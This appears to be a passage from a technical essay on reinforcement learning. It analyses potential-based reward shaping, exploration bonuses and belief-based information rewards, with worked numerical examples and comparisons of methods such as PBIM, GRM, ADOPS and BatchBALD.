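In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. To see why, suppose four positions lead to a goal worth 100 points, each step between positions subtracts 1 point, and the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever earns more than one that finishes.

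The solution that Ng and colleagues proposed is to pay for changes in a potential. If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step back costs an extra 3 points, and a round trip loses 2 points, just as it did before the designer added anything. Over an endless run with a discount below 1 and a bounded potential $\Phi$, such bonuses sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever the agent does. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. With the bonus it becomes

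$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The shift is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best. It is also the same for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus is not potential-based, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal. Roughly, such a bonus adds up to different totals along two routes to the same place. If the totals differ by $\Delta$ and the task reward is $\Delta/2$ higher on the route with the smaller bonus, that route is better for the task, but the agent will take the other one. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to rule out such cases.

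The theorem allows any potential, but the ideal choice is the optimal value of each state, because the agent can then find the best action by looking one step ahead. In a grid world, Ng and colleagues approximated this value by the negative of the estimated number of steps to the goal, and the agent learned much faster. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that an agent can do without the bonus by adding the potential to its initial estimates of $Q$. It then makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the bonus. A potential-based bonus therefore works like a better first guess, which experience can correct.

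### A potential made of uncertainty

For a potential that depends on the agent's belief, take minus the entropy, so that knowledge counts as height, and write $H_t$ for the entropy after $t$ steps. The bonus and its discounted sum are

$$r_t = H_t - \gamma H_{t+1}, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = H_0 - \gamma^T H_T.$$

If entropy is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the last term vanishes as $T$ grows, so every policy earns $H_0$ over an infinite run. The table shows this for the ace among eight cards, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

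| Policy | Discounted information gain | Entropy-potential bonus at each step | Discounted total of that bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the ace at once | 3 | 3, then 0 | 3 |
| Ask three halving questions | 2.71 | 1.2, 1.1, 1, then 0 | 3 |
| Never look | 0 | 0.3 forever | 3 |

The idle agent receives 0.3 bits per step for remaining ignorant, which exactly offsets the penalty that discounted information gain imposes for remaining uncertain. The bonus therefore literally violates noise indifference, since an agent watching static also receives 0.3 bits per step. But the agent would receive the same amount facing a blank wall, so it has no reason to prefer the static. No policy can exploit this bonus, and for the same reason it cannot give an agent a lasting motive to explore.

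In a finite run, however, the leftover term $\gamma^T H_T$ still rewards knowledge and can change the best policy. After ten steps, the idle agent has earned only $3(1-0.9^{10}) = 1.95$ bits, while an agent that has found the ace has earned 3. Lidayan and colleagues show that if an agent maximises task reward plus bonus over $k$ steps, its task return over those steps is at most $2\gamma^k\phi_{\max}$ below the best possible, where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the potential. For the eight cards with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, this bound is about 0.03.

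Marek Grześ proposed in 2017 to remove the leftover term by setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode. If the potential measures knowledge, this in effect treats the agent as fully informed at the end, whatever it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues object to another way of cancelling bonuses at the end of an episode, arguing that observations keep their value after the episode ends. Their objection also applies to Grześ's proposal if the agent will use what it has learned in the next episode.

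Without discounting, the bonus is the fall in entropy. Its expected total satisfies evidence monotonicity when there are finitely many worlds and the prior rules none of them out. The same potential therefore rewards better evidence in the undiscounted case but is neutral in the discounted one.

### Why an ideal planner needs no bonus

Suppose an agent can use one of two machines at each step. Machine A always pays 1. Machine B pays 5 every time with probability 0.1, and otherwise never pays, so a single try settles the question. With $\gamma = 0.9$, using A forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Trying B once and then choosing the better machine is worth

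$$\frac{0.1\times 5 + 0.9\times\gamma\times 1}{1-\gamma} = 13.1.$$

An ideal Bayesian planner tries B without any bonus. It treats its own belief as part of its situation and accounts for how it would act on each possible result, so its calculation includes the value of finding out, in units of task reward. Lidayan and colleagues define this *value of information* as the increase in the optimal expected return due to what the agent has learned since the start. Facts that cannot improve the agent's decisions, such as what was on television, have no value.

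The planner also skips information when getting it would lower the expected task return. With $\gamma = 0.5$, trying B has an expected return of 1.9 and using A forever has a return of 2, so the planner never tries B. If a designer adds a bonus of more than 0.1 for the information, the planner tries B and its expected task return falls from 2 to 1.9. The entropy potential avoids this because it gives both plans the same total bonus of 0.47 bits.

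Because ideal planning is rarely feasible, many algorithms choose the policy that looks best under their current beliefs, as if they would never revise it. Lidayan and colleagues call these algorithms *certainty-equivalent* and use them as a model of common methods such as Q-learning and policy gradients. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certainty-equivalent agent values playing A forever at 10 and B forever at 5, so it never tries B. If it treats a bonus for B as part of the regular reward, anything above 0.5 per try makes it try B. One try removes the uncertainty, so an information-gain bonus falls to zero and the agent settles on the better machine. The bonus makes up for a flaw in the planning, so its right size depends on the algorithm as well as the environment.

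Lidayan and colleagues prove that a bonus based on a potential over the agent's whole history never changes which learning algorithm is best on average over the possible worlds. They tested this on pairs of slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An outer learning process trained a neural network to play ten rounds on each new pair. A potential equal to the number of times the network had pulled whichever machine paid out first helped the process find the optimal strategy sooner. When the researchers gave that number directly as a bonus, the network kept pulling that machine even if it later proved to be the bad one, and never reached the optimal strategy.

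They also prove a result for an agent that learns one task. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, the policy that maximises the combined reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. The number of different levers an agent has tried is such a potential. They also list information gain as an example, but its potential is minus the entropy, which can fall during a single run. A designer could instead use the highest value that minus the entropy has reached so far.

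They used this device in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Rewarding the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley produced policies that avoided the goal to collect more bonus. An ordinary potential based on that distance preserved the optimal policy but did not speed up learning. A potential based on the greatest distance so far, smoothed over time, preserved the optimal policy and sped up learning.

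### Count bonuses and optimism

Another way to help an agent that cannot plan its own learning is to make it optimistic. Suppose each action gives a random reward between 0 and 1 with an unknown average. After $n$ tries of an action, the observed average lies within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.14 after 100 tries and 0.07 after 400. An optimistic agent adds such a margin, $c/\sqrt n$, to each action's observed average and chooses the action with the highest sum.

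If all the true averages lie within their margins, each choice costs little. The highest sum is at least as large as the true average of the best action, and it exceeds the true average of the chosen action by at most two margins. So the agent loses at most $2c/\sqrt n$ on that step. Adding up over $N$ tries of the same action gives

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{2c}{\sqrt n} \le 4c\sqrt N,$$

and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Either the action is as good as the agent hoped, or trying it reduces the margin.

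In 2008, Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman extended the method to tasks in which actions also change the state. Their agent estimates a model of the environment from its experience, adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ to the estimated reward for each action in each state, and plans in the resulting model. $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ scales the bonus. Caron and colleagues explain that the bonus makes the agent optimistic, which leads to a "PAC-MDP" guarantee. With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy stays below a limit that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee assumes the states are already defined, but the counts depend on how the designer groups situations into states.

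Caron and colleagues interpret count bonuses as measures of how much the agent has yet to learn. This is loosely true, but the formula does not follow from any axiom about information. When an agent estimates an average from $n$ noisy measurements, the information gain from one more is about $0.72/n$ bits, which falls much faster than the count bonus, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The bonus is roughly proportional to the square root of the information gain. If four further measurements each bring the same gain $g$, a square-root reward gives a total of $4\sqrt g$ when they are rewarded one at a time, but only $\sqrt{4g} = 2\sqrt g$ when they are rewarded together. The bonus therefore fails sequential invariance as a measure of information, but it is about the right size for a safety margin on estimates, which is all the learning guarantee requires.

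Some learning guarantees also cover agents that seek information gain. In *MAXINFORL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) study an agent that sometimes takes the action with the highest expected information gain and otherwise takes the one that looks best for the task. They show that its average loss per step tends to zero in a simplified setting where the state never changes. Their main algorithm adjusts the weight of the information bonus automatically and outperformed the other methods they tested on standard control tasks.

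### Bonuses the agent has to repay

Most intrinsic rewards are not potential-based and may change the optimal policy, as *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, although they often improve learning in practice. In 2024 researchers found a way to convert nearly any of them. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a method called PBIM. The agent receives its usual bonuses $F_0, F_1, \dots$ until the last step of an episode of length $N$, and then pays them all back:

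$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n.$$

The powers of $\gamma$ offset the discounting, so the discounted total is exactly zero. The method works only if the bonus does not depend on later actions, which excludes most forms of empowerment.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the method under the name GRM, which can deduct each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end. They explain that bonuses that always cancel can still help because a learning agent responds to the immediate bonus long before it connects the later deduction with it, so the bonus guides its early exploration. With a delay of zero, each bonus cancels at once, which preserves the optimal policy but teaches the agent nothing. A guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved therefore does not ensure that a bonus helps the agent learn.

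They tested both methods on a small grid in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The plain bonus was $\alpha/n$ for the $n$-th visit to a position. Because the count restarted in every episode, the bonus never faded from one episode to the next, and the agent could gain by stalling. With $\gamma = 0.995$ and $\alpha = 0.025$, one step of delay reduces the goal's value of 1 by at most 0.005. The fourth count on the same square adds 0.00625, so the agent still gains by staying for it. The table shows the results for this setting. The "normalised" versions subtract the average bonus so that the agent does not learn to associate the end of an episode with a huge penalty.

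| Bonus | Training steps to converge (millions) | Average episode length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Plain count bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, not normalised | did not converge | 634.7 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 1.67 | 37.5 |
| GRM, delay 1, not normalised | 5.86 | 35.7 |

Episodes ended after 640 steps if the agent had not reached the goal. Most of the converted bonuses gave both faster learning and shorter routes than the plain one, but with $\alpha = 0.02$ the last method in the table did not converge.

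These gains did not carry over to a harder game. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using a novelty bonus computed by neural networks. The agent trained with PBIM never scored a point. To cancel earlier bonuses, PBIM subtracts an amount at the end of the episode that grows exponentially with the episode's length. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start of a 1,000-step episode means subtracting about 23,000 at the end. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but its scores were still significantly lower than those with the plain bonus. An older method, PIES, steadily reduces the bonus, which in this test reached zero by the middle of training. Its scores were good at first, fell sharply as the bonus neared zero, and never recovered.

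Their own method, ADOPS, keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action looks worse for the task than the agent's current policy, ADOPS caps the bonus so that the action also looks worse overall. If an action looks at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action does not look worse overall. Total bonuses can therefore differ between actions, which a potential-based bonus does not allow. This is compatible with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because their result concerns bonuses fixed without knowledge of the environment. ADOPS instead adjusts its bonuses using estimates of the values in the agent's environment. The proof for ADOPS assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy.

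In the game, all three versions of ADOPS beat the earlier policy-preserving methods. Only the version that phased in the correction during training was significantly better than the plain bonus ($p = 0.038$, with 20 runs of each). This is modest evidence, from one game and one type of bonus. The plain bonus also beat every earlier policy-preserving method, although it is not guaranteed to preserve optimal policies.

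### Agents whose purpose is knowledge

Some agents have no task other than to learn. A probe may survey a planet for scientists who have not yet decided what to ask, and a robot may practise before anyone gives it a job. Without a task reward, every policy is optimal, so a bonus that preserves the full set of optimal policies must have the same expected total under every policy. Such a bonus violates evidence monotonicity wherever one policy gathers strictly better evidence than another. In the alarm environment, for example, it must leave the agent indifferent between inspecting the machine and playing with the display, so no bonus can meet both requirements there.

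A fixed bonus can conflict with the task even under the weaker requirement that any policy that is best with the bonus also be best for the task. This requirement lets the bonus decide only between policies that are equally good for the task. A fixed bonus meets it when there is no task. But if the bonus is $\Delta$ larger for better evidence, it will override a task reward that is $\Delta/2$ larger for the worse evidence. The designer would have to shrink the bonus below the smallest difference that matters to the task, or adjust it to the task as ADOPS does.

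Defenders of the task-based view can reply that people always want knowledge for a reason, and that the designer should include its later uses in the task. If the probe's data will help to choose a landing site, the reward can be the quality of that choice, and an ideal planner will then gather the right evidence without a bonus. This approach requires the designer to list the possible uses and assign a probability to each. Forbes and colleagues restrict their work mainly to cases where the task reward is known and available. They add that agents trained on intrinsic reward alone do surprisingly well in some environments, and that this deserves closer theoretical study.

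## Whether it matters that evidence arrives at once or in steps

An exploring agent may have to choose between one complete answer and a series of partial ones. Viteri and colleagues test belief-based rewards on such a choice. There are sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each setting of four hidden bits. The agent first presses one of two buttons, which settles what it will learn. One button reveals all four bits on the first step. The other reveals the first three bits in order, one at a time, and the fourth stays hidden whatever the agent does later.

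The first button gives strictly better evidence. An agent that knows all four bits can reproduce the other button's three answers, but an agent that pressed the other button can only guess the fourth bit by flipping a coin. The other button's deficiency is therefore 1/2, however long the agent continues.

### Four bits at once or three in turn

Suppose the agent's belief is spread evenly over $m$ worlds and an answer rules out half of them. The probability of each surviving world rises from $1/m$ to $2/m$, and the rest fall to zero. Information gain is 1 bit. The Absolute reward is also 1, because each of the $m$ probabilities changes by $1/m$. The other two rewards are

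$$\text{Brier: } m\cdot\frac{1}{m^2}=\frac1m, \qquad \text{Hellinger: } \frac m2\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac2m}-\sqrt{\tfrac1m}\Big)^2+\frac m2\cdot\frac1m = 2-\sqrt2\approx 0.586.$$

If all four bits arrive together, the probability of one world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the probabilities of the other fifteen fall to zero. The Absolute reward is then 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. The table gives undiscounted totals. Its last column is for a third button that would reveal all four bits one at a time.

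| Reward | All four at once | Three in turn, never the fourth | All four in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Brier | 15/16 | 7/16 | 15/16 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.34 |
| Absolute | 1.875 | 3 | 4 |

The total Hellinger reward is 17% higher for three bits learned one at a time than for four bits learned at once, and the total Absolute reward is 60% higher. Making the agent more patient does not help. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total reward for the three single bits is $1+\gamma+\gamma^2$ times the reward for one, so the Hellinger agent presses the wrong button when $\gamma$ is above about 0.85, and the Absolute agent does so when $\gamma$ is above about 0.56.

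The agent ends up with the same evidence in the first and last columns, so any difference between them comes from timing. Information gain and the Brier reward do not change, but the Hellinger total rises by more than half and the Absolute total more than doubles. The gap grows with the number of bits, since neither the Hellinger nor the Absolute reward can exceed 2 for a single update. Learning $n$ fair bits at once earns $2(1-2^{-n/2})$ under Hellinger and $2(1-2^{-n})$ under Absolute, so an Absolute agent earns more from learning two fair bits in turn than from learning a million at once.

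The two rewards come from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which studies agents whose only goal is to learn. Viteri and colleagues note that the example does not contradict that paper's guarantee, which concerns predicting what could happen next from the agent's present position. Once the agent has pressed the second button, nothing it can observe depends on the fourth bit, so it can predict everything it could observe without knowing that bit.

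### The path of belief and its ends

For information gain and the Brier reward, the expected reward at each step is the increase in a potential. The Brier potential is $\sum_w p(w)^2$, which goes from 1/16 to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 as the four bits arrive. The rewards are the differences between successive values, so the intermediate values cancel and the total depends only on the first and last. Hellinger and Absolute have no such potential, and their totals depend on the agent's intermediate beliefs.

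For the Absolute reward, this follows from the theorem that no metric is valid. The Hellinger reward needs another explanation, because it is the square of a distance, and so is the Brier reward, which does add up. Take one world whose probability moves from $q$ to $p$ and then to $r$. For the Brier reward,

$$(r-q)^2=(p-q)^2+(r-p)^2+2(p-q)(r-p).$$

A Bayesian agent expects $r$ to average $p$, so the last term averages to zero and the two steps earn the same on average as receiving all the evidence at once. In the Hellinger version, the last term is $2(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)(\sqrt r-\sqrt p)$. The average of $\sqrt r$ is below $\sqrt p$ whenever further evidence could change the belief, so this term generally does not average to zero.

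Receiving evidence in steps rather than at once can raise or lower the total reward. Suppose a single hidden bit is printed on a label, and the agent can first take a blurred photograph that shows the right value 75% of the time. The photograph moves the agent's belief that the bit is 1 from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25, and reading the label then reveals the bit.

| Reward | Label only | Photograph, then label |
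|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 1 | 0.19 + 0.81 = 1 |
| Brier | 0.5 | 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5 |
| Hellinger | 0.586 | 0.068 + 0.451 = 0.519 |
| Absolute | 1 | 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 |

The Absolute agent takes the photograph although the label makes it redundant. The Hellinger agent has the opposite problem, because if it has to wait a step for the label, it earns more by doing nothing than by taking a free photograph in the meantime. The Hellinger reward thus favours learning the parts of a compound answer separately, but not reaching a single answer through weak evidence.

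The Hellinger reward's excess is also limited. The reward for an update never exceeds the information gain measured in natural logarithms, so an agent can expect at most 0.693 for each bit it learns, or 2.77 for four bits. The Absolute reward has no comparable limit.

Path dependence also explains why the undiscounted Hellinger and Absolute rewards appear to succeed in the alarm environment. Both favour inspecting the machine, which is the better policy, while information gain and Brier leave all policies tied. Every policy's belief approaches certainty about the actual world, so the totals can differ only because of the path the belief takes. Inspection adds one more large change of belief, which raises the Absolute total from 1.63 to 2 and the Hellinger total from 1.01 to 1.17. The same path dependence makes both rewards select the worse policy in the four-bit example.

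### What discounting does to information gain

Discounting breaks sequential invariance even for information gain. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that learns four bits at once receives a reward of 4, but an agent that learns them one at a time receives $1+0.9+0.81+0.729=3.44$. The Brier reward falls proportionally more, from 0.94 to 0.74, because it is largest for the last bit, which is discounted most.

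The loss is the penalty on remaining uncertainty described earlier. If $h_t$ is the expected entropy after $t$ steps, the discounted return is $h_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}h_t$, because each $h_t$ with $t\ge1$ appears in the sum twice, with weight $-\gamma^{t-1}$ as the entropy at the end of step $t$ and with weight $\gamma^t$ as the entropy at the start of the next step.

With $\gamma=0.9$, discounting therefore lowers the agent's total reward at each step by a tenth of the entropy that remains, and later reductions are themselves discounted. When four bits arrive one at a time, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 bits remain, so the reductions add up to $0.1\,(3+1.8+0.81)=0.56$. This is the difference between the total reward of 4 when the bits arrive at once and 3.44 when they arrive in turn.

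The same sum can be written using $V_t=h_0-h_t$, the information the agent expects to have after $t$ steps. It becomes $(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}V_t$, a weighted average in which the weight on $V_t$ is the probability that a run ends after step $t$ if it has a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending after each step. For example, if that chance is 10%, the information the agent can expect to have at the end is exactly its discounted return with $\gamma=0.9$. Viteri and colleagues use a version of this identity to prove that inspection is optimal in the alarm environment at every discount below 1, since an inspecting agent expects to have more information at every step and therefore has a higher weighted average.

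Whether this impatience is a fault depends on when someone will need the knowledge. For a probe that could fail at any moment, the random deadline fairly describes the situation, and the discount should match the risk of failure. Discounting becomes a problem when one policy learns more early on but another learns more in total. With a discount factor below about 0.81, an agent prefers three bits at once to four bits received one per step, so it never learns the fourth. With $\gamma=0.9$ it prefers three bits now to four bits three steps later, and with $\gamma=0.99$ it will wait up to 28 steps for the extra bit. If nobody will read the results for a year, an agent that takes the three bits loses evidence and gains nothing by having the rest sooner.

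Without a discount, an agent earns 4 bits whether it presses the button today or after a million steps, so it loses nothing by waiting one more step. If it always breaks the tie by waiting, it never presses the button and earns nothing. Its total reward can also be infinite. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two ways to make the total converge for an information-seeking agent, either discounting or a prior with finite entropy, but its discussion of such agents uses a finite horizon instead. With a horizon of ten steps, four bits earn a reward of 4 however they are spread over those steps, but an answer that arrives on the eleventh step earns nothing.

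A slight discount is thus a reasonable way to make an agent act, provided the designer takes the date of use into account when choosing it. The potential-based bonus that cancels the effect of discounting can't replace it, because over an endless run the bonus gives the same total to an agent that never observes anything as to one that does.

Discounting also cannot repair a reward that favours steps, because the discount factor $\gamma$ that works for one way of dividing the evidence fails for another. For fair bits, the Absolute reward gives the same total whether any number of bits arrive at once or in turn if $\gamma$ is exactly 1/2. In the example of the photograph and the label, the two options are equal only if $\gamma$ is 2/3.

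### Suspense and surprise

Some people want evidence to arrive slowly. A reader who learns the murderer's name on the first page has received all the information in the novel and little of the pleasure. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, model an audience that values information as entertainment and ask how an author or a sports league should release it. A period has more suspense if the audience expects its belief to change a lot in the next one, and more surprise if its belief has just changed a lot. In symbols, with $\mu_t$ for the belief at time $t$,

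$$\text{suspense}_t=u\Big(\mathbb E_t\sum_w(\mu_{t+1}(w)-\mu_t(w))^2\Big), \qquad \text{surprise}_t=u\Big(\sum_w(\mu_t(w)-\mu_{t-1}(w))^2\Big).$$

The function $u$ is increasing and strictly concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The standard choice is the square root, which makes surprise the Euclidean distance between successive beliefs.

The term inside the brackets is the Brier reward. Its expected total is the same for every plan that reveals the whole truth by the end, so a novelist has a fixed "budget of variance" to divide among chapters. Because $u$ is concave, spreading the variance out increases suspense. A novel that uses $x$ in each of $T$ chapters has suspense $T\,u(x)$, while one that uses it all in a single chapter has only $u(Tx)$. Revealing everything at once gives the lowest suspense and surprise of any plan that ends with full disclosure.

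In the four-bit example, suspense is 0.97 if all four bits arrive together, 1.10 if only three arrive, one at a time, and 1.81 if all four arrive one at a time. The audience would therefore give up the fourth bit to receive the other three in turn rather than all four together, as the Hellinger and Absolute agents do. This preference comes from the concave function, not the squared distance. Ely and colleagues extend the definition of suspense to any strictly concave measure of uncertainty, and with entropy in place of the Brier measure, the three values are 2, 3 and 4. Under the entropy measure, a four-chapter novel is most suspenseful if it reveals one bit per chapter.

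Ely and colleagues prove that, for any such measure, suspense is highest when uncertainty falls by the same amount in every period. Suppose the only question is whether the main suspect is guilty, the odds start even, and the novel has four chapters. With the Brier measure, the reader's probability for the more likely answer should be 0.75 after the first chapter, then 0.85, 0.93 and 1. Each later chapter has a small chance of a twist that reverses which answer is more likely. That chance falls from 15% in the second chapter to 9% in the third and 7% in the fourth, while the twists become larger.

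There is some evidence that people respond this way. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) reports an experiment based on blackjack, in which the definition of suspense helped to explain how participants felt from moment to moment. However, Ely and colleagues cite other economic models in which people prefer to learn everything at once, and a 2011 study by Christenfeld and Leavitt that found that readers prefer spoilers, though only when the experimenters announced them separately instead of working them into the text.

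A taste for suspense can even be useful. A single vote rarely decides anything, but Ely and colleagues suggest that many voters follow political news because it is exciting, and so become better informed by evidence they would otherwise ignore. An exploring agent is already rewarded for looking at evidence, so the question is whether preferring gradual disclosure would improve what it learns.

One reason to doubt this is that the length of a step is often arbitrary. In Ely and colleagues' model, adding periods raises the audience's utility. They call this unappealing where the choice of a period is arbitrary, and suggest dividing the total by $\sqrt T$ to offset it. A robot's designer faces the same problem when choosing how often its camera takes a picture, because under the Absolute reward a faster camera can bring a larger reward for the same knowledge.

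The possible excess has no limit. Ely and colleagues cite a result by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir on how far a belief about one yes-or-no question can move in $T$ steps. Starting from even odds, the largest expected total movement of the probability grows like $0.4\sqrt T$. The Absolute reward counts the movement for both answers, so it grows like $0.8\sqrt T$, reaching about 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000, whereas seeing the answer directly earns 1. An agent that can choose how blurred its photographs are could therefore spend all its time on a single bit, provided it takes weak enough looks at the right moments.

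A reward can be unaffected by the order of the evidence and still depend on whether the evidence arrives at once or in steps. Consider a primary election in which two candidates compete for delegates, each state gives all its delegates to its winner, and the states' results are independent. Ely and colleagues prove that the order in which the states vote has no effect on expected suspense or surprise under the square-root definition, whatever the sizes of the states. But holding all the votes on one day would give less of both than holding them one after another.

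## Who decides what counts as one question

Evidence can be divided over time. A designer can also divide an inquiry before the agent acts, by listing questions to answer, worlds to tell apart or states to count. Many such lists can describe the same knowledge, and some rewards depend on which list the designer chooses.

### Payment per question

Suppose a door is locked with probability 1/2, and an agent is rewarded separately for the information it gains about each question on a list. If the only question is "is the door locked?", trying the handle earns 1 bit. If the list has $m$ wordings of that question, such as "is the door unlocked?" and "would the door open?", trying the handle once earns $m$ bits.

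Let $Q_1,\dots,Q_m$ be the questions. If an observation answers all of them completely, the separate rewards exceed the joint information gain by

$$\sum_{i=1}^m H(Q_i) - H(Q_1,\dots,Q_m).$$

This excess is zero if the answers are independent, and positive otherwise. It is $m-1$ bits for the door and 1.35 bits for the eight questions about the position of the ace.

Separate rewards can also be too small when an observation only partly answers the questions. Suppose two fair coins lie under two cups, and the questions are whether the left coin shows heads and whether the right one does. A dealer reveals only whether the coins differ. Each coin still shows heads with probability 1/2, so the reward for each question is zero. But the dealer's statement reduces the possible combinations from four to two, which is a joint gain of 1 bit, and looking under either cup would now settle both questions.

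The chain rule corrects both errors. For an observation $O$,

$$I(Q_1,\dots,Q_m;O) = \sum_{i=1}^m I(Q_i;O \mid Q_1,\dots,Q_{i-1}).$$

Each question now earns only what the observation would tell someone who already knew the answers to the earlier questions. The first wording of the door question earns 1 bit and the other wordings earn nothing. The left coin earns nothing, but someone who knew the left coin could work out the right one from the dealer's answer, so the right coin earns 1 bit. The agent doesn't need to know the left coin, because the formula averages over both possibilities. For the ace, the eight questions earn 0.54, 0.52, 0.49, 0.45, 0.41, 0.34, 0.25 and 0 bits, which add up to 3.

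The order of the list affects the division of the total among the questions. If the right coin comes first, its reward is zero and the left coin's is one bit. The total is the same in either order. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this is true on every run, whereas the chain rule for successive pieces of evidence does not hold on every run.

### Double counting in practice

This problem is well known in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label. A common method, BALD, scores each example by the information its label should give about the model's parameters. A program that selects the ten highest-scoring examples at once may choose ten near-copies. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) gives the example of choosing two people from Alice, Bob and Carol. Adding the separate scores may favour Alice and Bob, even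 though replacing either with Carol would bring in more varied information. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that the summed scores exceed the joint score by a single term that depends on the labels' joint distribution. If the labels are independent given the parameters, this term is again the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy.

*BatchBALD* (2019) proposes scoring the whole batch jointly. One of its experiments used a training set with three slightly different copies of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Scoring images separately and requesting ten labels at a time led to poor performance. On the original images, joint scoring in batches of ten did almost as well as choosing one image at a time. Joint scoring can still pick the same point twice, as in a small example described in *Big Batch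 Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025). The paper attributes this to the method's difficulty in telling noisy labels from gaps in the model's knowledge.

An exploring agent can make the same mistake within a single plan. Some agents imagine short runs in a learned model and reward each step by how much several neural networks disagree about what will happen. If every step of the plan probes the same uncertain junction in a maze, each one earns the full reward. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, use the chain rule to derive a reward of the form

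$$r_t = \log\,(K_t + \nu - e_t),$$

where $K_t$ is the disagreement at step $t$, $\nu$ is the noise level, and $e_t$ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already explain. Suppose the disagreement is 4 and the noise level is 1. The first step earns $\ln 5 = 1.61$. A second step with exactly the same disagreement has $e_t = 4^2/5 = 3.2$ and earns $\ln 1.8 = 0.59$, while a step with unrelated disagreement earns 1.61 again. The repeated step still earns something because a second noisy measurement adds some information.

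On a task with a chain of rooms, this reward led to about ten times as many successes as scoring each step separately with the same networks. On a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, removing the correction for earlier steps slowed learning. The correction did not help on an easy task with few configurations to discover, where scoring each step separately reached full coverage sooner.

### Listing more worlds

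A reward may also depend on how finely the designer describes the worlds. The expected Brier reward is the rise in $\sum_w p(w)^2$. If there are two equally likely worlds and the agent learns which is actual, this sum goes from 1/2 to 1, and the reward is 1/2. If the description also includes the results of three unrelated coin tosses, there are sixteen worlds. Learning the same bit then takes the sum from 1/16 to 1/8, so the reward is only 1/16, although the information gain is 1 bit in both cases.

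If every world splits in the same proportions $\lambda_i$, the Brier reward shrinks by the same factor for every observation:

$$\sum_{w,i}\big(p(w)\lambda_i - q(w)\lambda_i\big)^2 = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^2\Big)\sum_w (p(w)-q(w))^2.$$

A designer could correct this by giving the bonus more weight. Uneven splits do more harm because they can change which observation looks best. Suppose a machine has one fault, which is in the pump with probability 0.4, the valve with probability 0.3, or the sensor with probability 0.3. The agent can test either the pump or the valve. The table shows the expected reward for each test when the designer lists the pump fault as one possibility and when the designer lists it as several equally likely ones that no test can tell apart.

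| Entries for the pump fault | Brier, pump test | Brier, valve test | Information gain, pump test | Information gain, valve test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The Brier agent tests the pump when there is a single entry and the valve when there are two or more, even though the machine and the tests are the same.

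Such splits do not change the Hellinger and Absolute rewards, since each term is proportional to $\lambda_i$ and the $\lambda_i$ sum to 1. But neither reward has sequential invariance, so of the four rewards Viteri and colleagues compare, only information gain has both properties.

### Invariance under compression

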